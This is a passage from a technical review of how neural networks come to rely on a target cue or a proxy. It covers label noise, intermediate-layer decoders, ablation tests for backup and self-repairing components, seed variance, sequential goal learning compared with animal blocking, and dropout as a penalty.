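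The hair-colour task is better evidence of learning. A network that started from random weights reached 85.0% after last-layer retraining, close to the 88.3% with pretraining. An ImageNet network with no training on the task reached 73.1%.

### Wrong labels can damage a good representation

Mistakes in the labels can make the target less predictive than the proxy. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed this in a two-layer linear network trained on squared error. Let T be the size of the noise in the relation between target and label, and P the same for the proxy. The lowest training loss comes from giving the target a share of

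P² / (T² + P²).

If the proxy is twice as noisy as the target, the target's share is 80%. If the target is twice as noisy as the proxy, its share is 20%. Retraining the last layer then has to scale up this small share, which also scales up some of the useless proxy. When the target is the less noisy cue, the error after long training and last-layer retraining is provably at most 1 + T²/P² times the lowest possible error, where T and P are the noise levels of the target and the proxy. In the first example, that is at most 25% above the lowest possible error. No such guarantee holds when the target is noisier.

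They then flipped labels in real datasets and compared retraining the last layer of a fine-tuned network with retraining the last layer of the pretrained network it came from. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when the labels were correct and lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% were wrong. Fine-tuning was already harmful with 6% of labels wrong, just above the 5% of pictures whose background didn't match the bird. On paired pictures, the effect ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12.

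So a pretrained network can lose a target it represented well. Ye and colleagues prevented most of this loss by freezing a quarter of the pretrained features. When 10% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, this raised worst-group accuracy after retraining from 87.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 92.4%.

### Looking before the last layer

A cue missing from the last hidden layer may still be represented in an earlier one. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained linear classifiers on every layer of frozen networks, using data in which the proxy was no longer reliable. On coloured digits, the best earlier layer of a convolutional network beat the last hidden layer by 16.8 percentage points. On Waterbirds, the last two hidden layers scored 94.0% and 93.9%. Using earlier layers improved results only slightly for vision transformers.

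The advantage of earlier layers was greatest with little data. When Uselis and Oh used 3% or less of the retraining data, earlier layers did 27 points better on a set of celebrity photographs with several proxies. But earlier layers are closer to the raw picture, where every cue is present in some form. A high score from an earlier layer is therefore evidence of learning only if it is higher than the score from the same layer of an untrained network.

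### Reweighting a target or learning it again

A network that represents the target but follows the proxy still counts as using the proxy. The decoder result helps show what it would take to change that behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network on a balanced set of bird pictures and got 93.1% worst-group accuracy. Training all the layers from scratch on the same pictures gave 35.6%. The set was far too small for a network to learn the features from it, but large enough for a network that already had them to learn which ones to use.

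More elaborate training may add less than it seems to in such cases. Group DRO, a method that minimises the loss on the worst-performing group, reached 90.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of both networks, Group DRO scored 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%. Group DRO had mainly improved the output weights, and the two networks' features were about equally good. On each of their six datasets, no method they tested beat ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 points once they had retrained every network's last layer.

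If decoders do no better than the controls at any layer, the target is suppressed, and a new output layer would have little information about it to use. The earlier layers instead have to learn the target from examples that the proxy gets wrong.

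## Testing for backups that single removals miss

Most of the tests so far change one cue or one part of the network at a time. If either of two cues is enough for the right answer, changing either one alone may have no effect. Philosophers of causation have long studied this problem, using examples much simpler than a neural network.

### Two rocks and one bottle

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event caused another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies a well-known counterexample to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, so by Lewis's rule neither rock broke the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

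Now suppose that Suzy's rock hits the bottle first. The bottle would still have broken without her throw, so again neither throw counts as a cause under the rule, but most people would say that Suzy broke it. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect before a backup can. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which one neuron triggers an effect that a backup neuron would otherwise have triggered.

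In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) notes that the exact meaning of both terms is often hard to pin down. He defines them with equations that give each variable's value in terms of the others. Equations also make the difference between preemption and overdetermination easy to see in a network.

### The same answers from two different networks

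Take a network that outputs 1 ("yes") if cue A or cue B is present, and 0 if neither is. When both are present,

effect of removing A = 1 − 1 = 0

effect of removing B = 1 − 1 = 0

effect of removing both = 1 − 0 = 1.

To divide the joint effect between the cues, you can remove them one after the other and credit each with the drop that follows its removal. If A goes first, A gets 0 and B gets 1, and the credits are reversed if B goes first. Averaging the two orders gives each cue one half. This averaging rule is the Shapley value from game theory.

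The table compares this network with one that needs both cues and one that adds half a point for each.

| Output | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Add A to an input with neither | Credit for each cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if A or B is present | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 1 only if both are present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| ½ for each cue present | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Each cue gets half the credit in all three networks, so the credits don't show what happens when one cue is missing. Adding one cue to an input that has neither does reveal the "or" rule. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the same point about connections inside a network. Removing connections one at a time finds the "and" and additive ones but misses some or all of the "or" ones. Restoring them one at a time in a disrupted network finds the "or" connections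 but can miss the "and" ones, so they recommend doing both.

Suppose next that each cue has its own internal route to the output. In a parallel version of the "or" network, each route is active whenever its cue is present. In a standby version, A's route switches B's route off:

activity of B's route = B × (1 − A).

| Cues present | Output of both versions | B's route, parallel version | B's route, standby version |
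|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two versions produce identical outputs, so no test that only changes the input can distinguish them, even one that removes both cues. An internal test can distinguish them by recording the activity of B's route when both cues are present, holding the route at that value, and then removing A's route. The output stays at 1 in the parallel version and falls to 0 in the standby version.

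Lewis handled preemption similarly, by also counting C as a cause if a chain of dependence connects it to the effect. The standby network has such a chain, but the parallel network doesn't. In the standby network, once A's route has switched B's off, the output depends on the rest of A's route.

The two versions will behave the same on new inputs of these four kinds, but the difference matters to someone who wants to edit or compress the network, or to know which cue produced a particular answer. Here a cue can only be present or absent. If A could also point to "no", conflict cases might show which cue has priority, as they did for the earlier network that followed A unless A was missing.

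### Later layers that make up for a loss

Language models compensate when researchers remove parts of them. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its logits from the final total. The attention layers, which bring in information from earlier in the text, each contain several heads that work in parallel. MLP layers sit between the attention layers and process each position separately.

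In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a certain baseball player played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt.

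The total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts, though it ought to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also disrupt the layers after it. When the researchers removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the preferred word lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

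Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups came from dropout, which trains a network to work with some neurons missing. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They suggest that training might occasionally break parts of a network and so favor backups, but they call this a conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed attention heads one at a time from several families of models and tested the models on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired the other 0.3. They found repair in many later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's contribution, so removing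 the head raised the logit.

Rushing and Nanda also found two kinds of repair that need no second route to the answer. One comes from a late step that divides the running total by its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves the rest larger than before. Suppose the right word has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head enlarges the rest by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. They estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

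The other kind comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components add. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the pair adds 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This looks like compensation for 70% of the loss, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

### Removing several heads at once

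The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The test text mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three heads do most of the name copying, and earlier researchers had identified eight backups for them.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the margin between the logits of the two names. Removing the three main heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The backups were partly active before the main heads were removed, so they fall somewhere between the parallel and standby versions.

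The researchers then ran the freezing test, removing the main heads while holding the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had helped preserve the answer.

Testing every combination of heads for backups is impractical, because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and far more sets of larger sizes. Gong and colleagues' method starts from a known main set and measures the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the main set in place and once without it. The heads whose effect grows most when the main set is gone are the likely backups. This takes 284 evaluations for 141 candidates. The method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

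They also proved that a perfectly idle backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in these measurements of the intact model. So a search that first discards every component with no individual effect may discard the backups too. The evidence for the method is weaker on other mechanisms, where its scores agreed with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 cases but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

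The method has to start from a main set of components. In cases of preemption, researchers can usually find one, because removing the active component has at least some effect or changes the activity of later components. With simultaneous overdetermination, no component stands out, and Mueller argues that researchers may have to search over sets. Mueller also noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

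*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a possible case of backups in transformers trained to sort. Removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1%, whereas removing them all together lowered it by 43.8%, about 14 times as much. That ratio alone doesn't show that the components back each other up, because 14 components whose effects simply added up would give the same ratio. Testing for backups requires comparing the drop from removing them all with the sum of the individual drops.

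Removing more components does not always do more damage. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and the margin fell less than when they replaced only the 26 heads of the known name-copying circuit. They prove that the effect of a joint removal is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. These terms can be positive or negative, so one cannot predict the total from single removals.

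### A backup or a released brake

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that much apparent repair comes from components that were already opposing the removed signal and oppose it less once it is gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that removing a component entirely gives too little information, because it tests only one level of damage. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the damage reaches some threshold, whereas a component that was already opposing the signal should change steadily as the signal weakens.

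Researchers tested for backups in four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the verdict, and the researchers gradually reduced or reversed the signal in these neurons. Of 81 later components, 68 changed almost linearly with the signal, and 52 of those changed in the direction that offset the loss. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-copying heads that the test could reach also changed almost linearly, and all seven offset the loss.

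This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on these two tasks, but weaker evidence against a second route. Gong and colleagues also found a response that grew gradually as they removed more of the main heads, and their freezing test showed that this response preserved part of the answer. A head can respond linearly and still supply the right name when the main heads are gone.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on the name-copying task in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. In models of different sizes, they removed heads that supplied about 0.8 of the margin, then repeated the removal with other heads frozen. The "suppressors" in the table are heads that normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to give.

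| Model size (parameters) | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model's margin rose slightly after the damage. Freezing only its backups made little difference, because the suppressors could still weaken enough to offset most of the loss. Nearly all of the loss appeared only when both were frozen, so finding what repairs a network can also require joint removals. In the largest model, the backups still reduced the loss by 0.30, but there was much less suppression to release, and most of the damage reached the output. A removal that seems harmless in a small model may therefore be harmful in a larger one.

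### Copies of one cue, or different cues

None of these backups shows that a language model follows two cues. In GPT-2 small, the main heads and the backups copy the same name from the same text, so they are duplicate routes for one cue. Having ten such routes for the target would not change which cue a network follows.

Duplication of this kind is common. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained new linear classifiers on random subsets of the 2,048 neurons in an image classifier's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a random 20% of the neurons gave accuracy within 5% of the whole layer's. The amount of duplication depended on the task. To keep 90% of the full accuracy, they could discard 90% of the neurons on CIFAR-10 but only 20% on a set of flower photographs with 102 classes.

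So removing a few neurons may change little even when the network depends heavily on what they encode. But the researchers trained a new classifier for each subset, so their result shows what can be decoded from those neurons. The network's own output layer might do much worse with four-fifths of its inputs missing.

A model can also use a proxy through several redundant routes. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examines a language model that uses a name as a shortcut. Blocking the model's access to the name in a single layer reduced its use of the shortcut by up to 41.2 percentage points, and blocking four layers together reduced it further. Removing a single head reduced it by at most 8.8 points. A tester who removed only single heads might conclude that the name had little influence.

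Chen and colleagues' results suggest that backups are usually copies. In the name-copying task, nearly all the "or" connections they found in GPT-2 small joined components with the same function. Additive connections contributed much more to the output than "or" connections. The evidence comes from one small model and one task, but it gives some reason to suspect copies first when two components can replace each other.

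Different cues can also back each other up. When Jia and Wu fine-tuned Qwen3, the question served as a backup for the reward notes. Removing the notes from the input exposed this second cue, which a search for duplicated heads alone would not have identified.

Combining the two sorts of removal can show which kind of backup a network has. Suppose routes 1 and 2 are each enough to produce the answer. An experimenter can give the network inputs that contain B but not A, and disable each route in turn. If neither route can produce the answer on its own, both depend on A. If route 2 still can, it can use B or some other cue that remains in the input.

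### What each pattern of results supports

The next table starts from inputs on which A and B both point to the right answer. "Unchanged" means that the logit stays the same, not just the answer.

| Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer lost | Unchanged | Answer lost | Exclusive use of A |
| Logit falls | Logit falls | Logit falls by the sum of the two | Shared use, in proportion to the falls |
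| Answer lost | Answer lost | Answer lost | The network needs both cues |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Answer lost | Either cue is enough |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The network uses some other cue |

In the fourth row, conflict cases may show that one cue has priority, and the freezing test shows whether the other is active or only a backup. If removing parts of the network gives the fourth pattern but removing A from the input gives the first, the parts are copies of a route for A. The answer to the target-or-proxy question is then simply A.

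Mixed rules such as "both, in these proportions" and "A unless A is absent" are also definite answers. A tester should report such a rule even though it is neither the target nor the proxy, as with the maze network that went to the cheese if it was nearby and to the corner otherwise.

How a network combines the two cues matters more than the fact that it uses both. A network that uses the target unless the target is absent goes wrong only when the target is missing and the proxy misleads. One that uses the proxy unless the proxy is absent goes wrong whenever the two conflict, although it does well on any test from which the proxy has been removed. The "or" network outputs "yes" whenever either cue is present, which is correct if the target is there and wrong if only the proxy is.

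## Repeating the training with other seeds and other task orders

Developers can use conflict cases, decoders and removals to describe one trained network in detail, but not to determine whether retraining it with another seed would give the same result.

Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 15 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the seed. The copies had almost identical test accuracies. They then showed each network an unfamiliar object, one object of the same shape and another of the same colour, and checked whether its activations for the first object were closer to those for the shape match or the colour match. The shape match was closer 62.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points between networks. A network's rate of shape matching had no clear relation to its accuracy.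 The rate also changed by up to three standard deviations during training, so it depends on when training stops as well as on the seed.

### Reporting a set of runs

An average over runs hides whether each copy follows one cue or all of them switch between cues, but a second number can separate the two cases. Let p be the share of conflict cases in which one network follows colour, and p̄ the average of p over all the networks. Then

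share of the variation that lies between runs = (variance of p across networks) / (p̄ × (1 − p̄)).

This ratio is 1 if every network always follows a single cue, and 0 if all the networks divide their answers in the same proportion. For Ritter and colleagues' networks it is 0.049² / (0.628 × 0.372), or about 1%. Nearly all the variation was between pictures, although they call the variation between seeds large. The networks shared a general preference for shape. With only 50 test cases, even the 1% could be noise.

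A small set of runs can also miss exceptions. If none of n runs shows some behaviour, that behaviour could still occur in up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of all such runs, at the usual 95% confidence.

| Runs, none showing the behaviour | Highest rate still plausible | Chance that this many runs would include a 1-in-500 behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 45% | 1% |
| 10 | 26% | 2% |
| 100 | 3% | 18% |
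| 500 | 0.6% | 63% |

Listing every run therefore helps. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) does this for five pairs of networks on a block-pushing task. One network in each pair had a design that treats rotated scenes alike, and the other was ordinary. On orientations absent from training, the error changed by −3.8 to +0.3 degrees for the networks with the special design and rose by 4.5 to 15.2 degrees for the ordinary ones. The ranges don't overlap, which is good evidence that the design makes a difference, but five runs are too few to rule out an exception in one run out of ten.

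Ritter and colleagues suggest that a developer who dislikes a network's bias could pick a better seed. That works only if the seed's advantage carries over to new inputs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested this for a different property, the share of inputs on which a proof guarantees that small changes won't alter the answer. The correlation between networks' scores on two test sets was at least 0.97 for handwritten digits, but as low as 0.31 for pictures of frost on Mars. A network chosen for its behaviour on one set of conflict cases therefore needs testing on another.

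### A lottery between sufficient cues

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) explains how the seed can determine which cue a network learns. The theory concerns "multi-view" data, in which any one of several features is enough to identify a class. For example, a car in a photograph may be recognizable from its headlights, wheels or windows alone.

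In their simplest example, a class has two cues. Both appear in 80% of its examples, only the first in 10% and only the second in the other 10%. The network quickly learns one of the cues, which gives it the right answer for 90% of the examples. Those examples then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the other cue, so it uses their noise to memorise them. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data. A network that happens to learn the other cue gets the same two scores.

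The starting weights determine which cue the network learns because a small lead compounds, as it did in the two-path model. In the main case that Allen-Zhu and Li analyse, a neuron's output is at first proportional to the fourth power of its match with a cue, so the match grows at a rate proportional to its cube. If two cues are equally strong but the match with one starts 10% higher, the match with the other will have grown only 2.4-fold by the time the first is growing explosively.

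Their theorems assume the following:

- There are many classes, each with two cues, and all the cues are at right angles to one another.
- Each cue occupies a few patches of an otherwise noisy input.
- A small share μ of the examples show one of their class's two cues only weakly.
- The network has two layers and a smoothed version of ReLU, and it trains by gradient descent on cross-entropy from random starting weights.

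Under these conditions, a single network almost certainly fits the training data perfectly and misclassifies a fraction between 0.49μ and 0.51μ of new examples. It fails on about half of the examples that lack a strong second cue. Averaging the outputs of a modest number of separately trained networks lowers the error to at most 0.001μ, because together the networks have learned all the cues.

A single network can learn both cues. Allen-Zhu and Li prove this for knowledge distillation, which trains a network to reproduce an ensemble's outputs instead of the labels. Examples of one class contain faint traces of another class's cues, and the ensemble gives the other class a small probability whichever of its cues appears. The new network has to learn both cues to reproduce these probabilities, even though one would have been enough to fit the labels.

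Experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, tested the multi-view theory. Ten networks of the same standard design, trained from different seeds, averaged 71.7% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, but their ensemble reached 76.9%. Training all ten jointly as one large network gave 68.9%, so the gain did not come from size. Distilling the ensemble into one network gave 73.7%. In another test, new networks received an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained network. Single networks' accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, while the ensemble's fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. Ensembles gave no consistent benefit on artificial data that was drawn from bell curves and lacked the multi-view structure.

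These experiments are good evidence that equally accurate networks learn different things, but they don't establish that each network learned exactly one cue from a pair, as the theorems describe. Chance also affects which cue a network learns only when the cues are similarly simple. On Shah, Tamuly and colleagues' data, ensembling didn't help when one cue was much simpler than the rest.

### Retraining the maze agent

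Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for such differences in the maze agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They first found that the original test was flawed because the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The agent seemed to prefer colour partly because it often could not see the line.

They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, which cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which also determined the training mazes. Each agent played the same 1,000 test mazes. An agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of mazes counts as a full preference.

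Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several that navigated just as well had no preference. When the choice was between the yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, so identical training had produced some agents that seemed to follow shape and others that seemed to follow colour.

Part of the explanation is that the agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. Nothing in the training favours one over the other. If the agent relies on the red grid, a green line is hard to see and the gem stands out. If it relies on the green grid, both objects are visible, and it tends to choose the line.

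To test this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their preference between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference between the yellow gem and a red line, so the colour channel explains much but not all of the behaviour. Agents trained to reach a red line on black could see it only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks the same. About half of them still chose a red gem over a yellow line, which remains unexplained.

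The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and searched their behaviour in 11 tests for anything unusual. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. The description of such outliers as 1 in 500 is based on this one agent, but a single case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. The search was also more likely to find some outlier than this particular one, because it covered many kinds of behaviour.

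### Goals learned one after another

The order of training tasks can also affect which cues an agent follows, and developers often choose that order, whereas seeds are arbitrary. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object in a maze, then trained many of them further to find a different object. Objects were black, red or blue, and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. The main analysis covered 108 agents, 12 trained on one goal and 96 on two in sequence. The modelling used these and another 190 agents, most of them trained with unrewarded distractor objects, for a total of 298.

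Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. The pairs included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. The researchers used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.7% of the remaining pairs that were not near-ties. Training did not require this consistency, because it gave the agents only one object to seek at a time.

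Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did. For example, an agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that mainly sought red things. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

Agents kept their preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When two goals shared a feature, training on the first also inhibited learning about the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross developed a stronger preference for red, but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order could therefore change the agent's preferences considerably, though the effect was weak when the goals shared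 no features.

### A model from animal learning

Psychologists have long known a similar effect as blocking. An animal first learns that a tone predicts food, and then the tone and a light appear together before the food. The animal may learn little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food. The Rescorla–Wagner model explains this with a single error for all the cues present:

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (maximum strength − total strength of all cues present).

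*Attention as Conditioning* (2025) shows that blocking requires the shared error. A simpler rule, which strengthens every cue that accompanies the outcome regardless of error, produces no blocking. With the shared error, n trials of the tone alone leave a fraction (1 − α)^n of the error, where α is the learning rate, and the light can gain only that fraction of what it would otherwise have gained. With α at 0.1 and eight trials, the fraction is 43%. Gradient starvation also depends on cues sharing one error.

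Brown and Young built a model of their agents on this idea. An object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If objects a and b have values v_a and v_b, the agent reaches a first with probability

e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. The model simulates training by raising the goal's value towards a limit, which is 1.43 in the fitted model. The goal's two features divide the increase in proportion to their strengths. The fitted strengths include 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond.

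The table shows the result of applying this rule to four training histories. For simplicity, every value starts at zero, and the calculation leaves out the model's "feature confusion" terms, which let training on one feature raise or lower the value of another.

| Goals in training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
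| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

In the third row, red already supplies 0.81 of the red cross's value when the second stage begins. Only 0.63 remains to be learned, and the cross gets about two-thirds of it. The diamond is absent from the second stage, so no error changes its value.

The full model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Using only an agent's training history, it correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. These percentages come from the data used to fit the model, but its loss on held-out training histories was only about 1% higher. A version that used only the last goal scored 77.3% on the first measure, and one that ignored the order of the goals scored 87.1%. The goals before the last one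 therefore mattered a great deal, but the order made little difference overall.

Blocking in animals is less reliable than the simple model suggests. *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported 15 failures to reproduce it. Soto replied in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that current theories already predict that the effect depends on details of the experiment. In simulations, for example, *PALMS* (2026) found less blocking when the second cue was more noticeable.

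*Selectivity in associative learning* (Boddez, Haesen and colleagues, 2014) adds that an animal may learn about a cue without showing it in its behaviour. Brown and Young measured only behaviour, so an agent that ignores crosses might still represent them as a possible goal. A decoder could help settle whether it does.

### Why colour wins in some studies and shape in others

Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to a bias built into convolutional networks, citing Ritter and colleagues and Feinman and Lake's *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018). Neither study is good evidence for a built-in bias. Ritter and colleagues' networks had learned from ImageNet, whose categories depend far more on shape than on colour. Feinman and Lake labelled objects by shape, and their convolutional network then generalised by shape after seeing as few as six examples of each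 of eight categories. Before training, it had matched objects by shape 38% of the time and by colour 42%. When they labelled objects by colour instead, the networks developed a colour bias, and needed less data than for the shape bias.

In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) varied how many shape and colour words they taught agents in a simulated room. They also taught the agents a nonsense word that always referred to an object of one particular colour and shape. An agent that learned eight words of each kind took the nonsense word to mean the colour. Agents took it to mean the shape only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. The researchers suggest that colour is easier because the agent receives it directly in the pixels, whereas it has to work out shape.

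That fits the preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues found. When they left colour out, the networks used the objects' size rather than their shape. But colour is not always easy to detect. A black object in Brown and Young's mazes matched the walls, and some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents could barely detect a green line.

Whether a network appears to prefer shape or texture also depends on the test. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) used pictures like those on which networks had seemed to prefer texture, but changed the procedure to resemble tests given to children. A wide range of trained networks then preferred shape.

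Labels and visibility don't fully explain why shape usually outweighed colour in Brown and Young's mazes. Colour and shape predicted the goal equally well there, and red and blue were visible against the walls. Some of the shapes may have been easier to detect than the colours, since the cross was almost twice as strong as red in the fitted model. But red was stronger than the diamond, so "shape beats colour" is too general a conclusion even for these mazes.

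### What belongs to the procedure and what to the run

If a preference recurs across seeds, we can attribute it to the training procedure, but only for the data, network and task order that the researchers tried. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so the red-diamond agent's preference for red might not recur if it were retrained with another seed. Their averages are better supported, because persistence and inhibition appeared across many combinations of goals and are therefore unlikely to result from the choice of seed.

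When the cue a network learns varies by chance from run to run, the training procedure determines only how likely each cue is. "It learns either wheels or headlights, about equally often" is then a complete description of the procedure, although each trained network may depend on just one of them. Someone about to deploy a particular network needs to test that network, even if 99 others all learned the same cue, because it could be the exception. They need to test again after each retraining.

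## Training methods that spread use over several cues

If a network uses only one cue, its developers can change the training method without changing the data. The best-known option is dropout, which has quite different effects depending on whether it switches off inputs or hidden neurons.

### Dropping inputs

Take a linear model trained on squared error, whose output is a sum of contributions, one for each cue. A contribution is the cue's input times its weight. At each step, dropout deletes each contribution with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the average output the same. A contribution c now varies randomly, with variance c² × p/(1 − p), and these variances add to the expected error:

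(y − sum of contributions)² + p/(1 − p) × (sum of squared contributions).

Dropout therefore penalises squared contributions. The penalty for one contribution of 1 is twice the total for two of ½, so sharing a contribution between cues lowers the penalty. A cue's size doesn't affect this, because a cue that is twice as large needs half the weight to contribute the same amount. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) describes the penalty as weight decay applied after rescaling every input to the same size. Ordinary weight decay matches this penalty only in special cases, such as the uncorrelated inputs of equal size in *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles* (2019).

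The next table shows the effect of three penalties on the earlier pair of cues, which always agree, with A twice as strong as B. The correct output is 1 or −1, each penalty has a coefficient of 1 (for dropout, p = ½), and the figures are for an example whose correct output is 1.

| Penalty on | A's contribution | B's contribution | Output with A removed | Output when A points to 1 and B to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
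| Squared contributions (input dropout) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Squared weights (weight decay) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Absolute weights | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Weight decay splits the output between the cues in proportion to their squared strengths, which gives the same 4 to 1 ratio as before. With the absolute-value penalty, each unit of output adds ½ to the penalty if it comes through A and 1 if it comes through B. Splitting the output has no offsetting benefit, so the model uses only A. Weight decay also leads to using only A in a network with a separate two-layer path for each cue, as in the earlier margin calculation.

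Input dropout can also help with rare cues. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* points out that in logistic regression, dropout doesn't penalise a cue's weight on examples where the cue is absent. Dropout should therefore do better than weight decay at learning cues that are rare but highly informative.

This assumes that dropout removes a whole cue at a time. In a picture, it usually removes single pixels. A cue spread evenly over m pixels has a penalty of only c²/m, so each cue's contribution ends up proportional to the number of pixels it covers. If A covers 100 pixels and B covers 25, the split is 4 to 1 again. To get equal shares, a developer has to know which pixels carry which cue and drop each cue's pixels together.

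### Dropping hidden neurons

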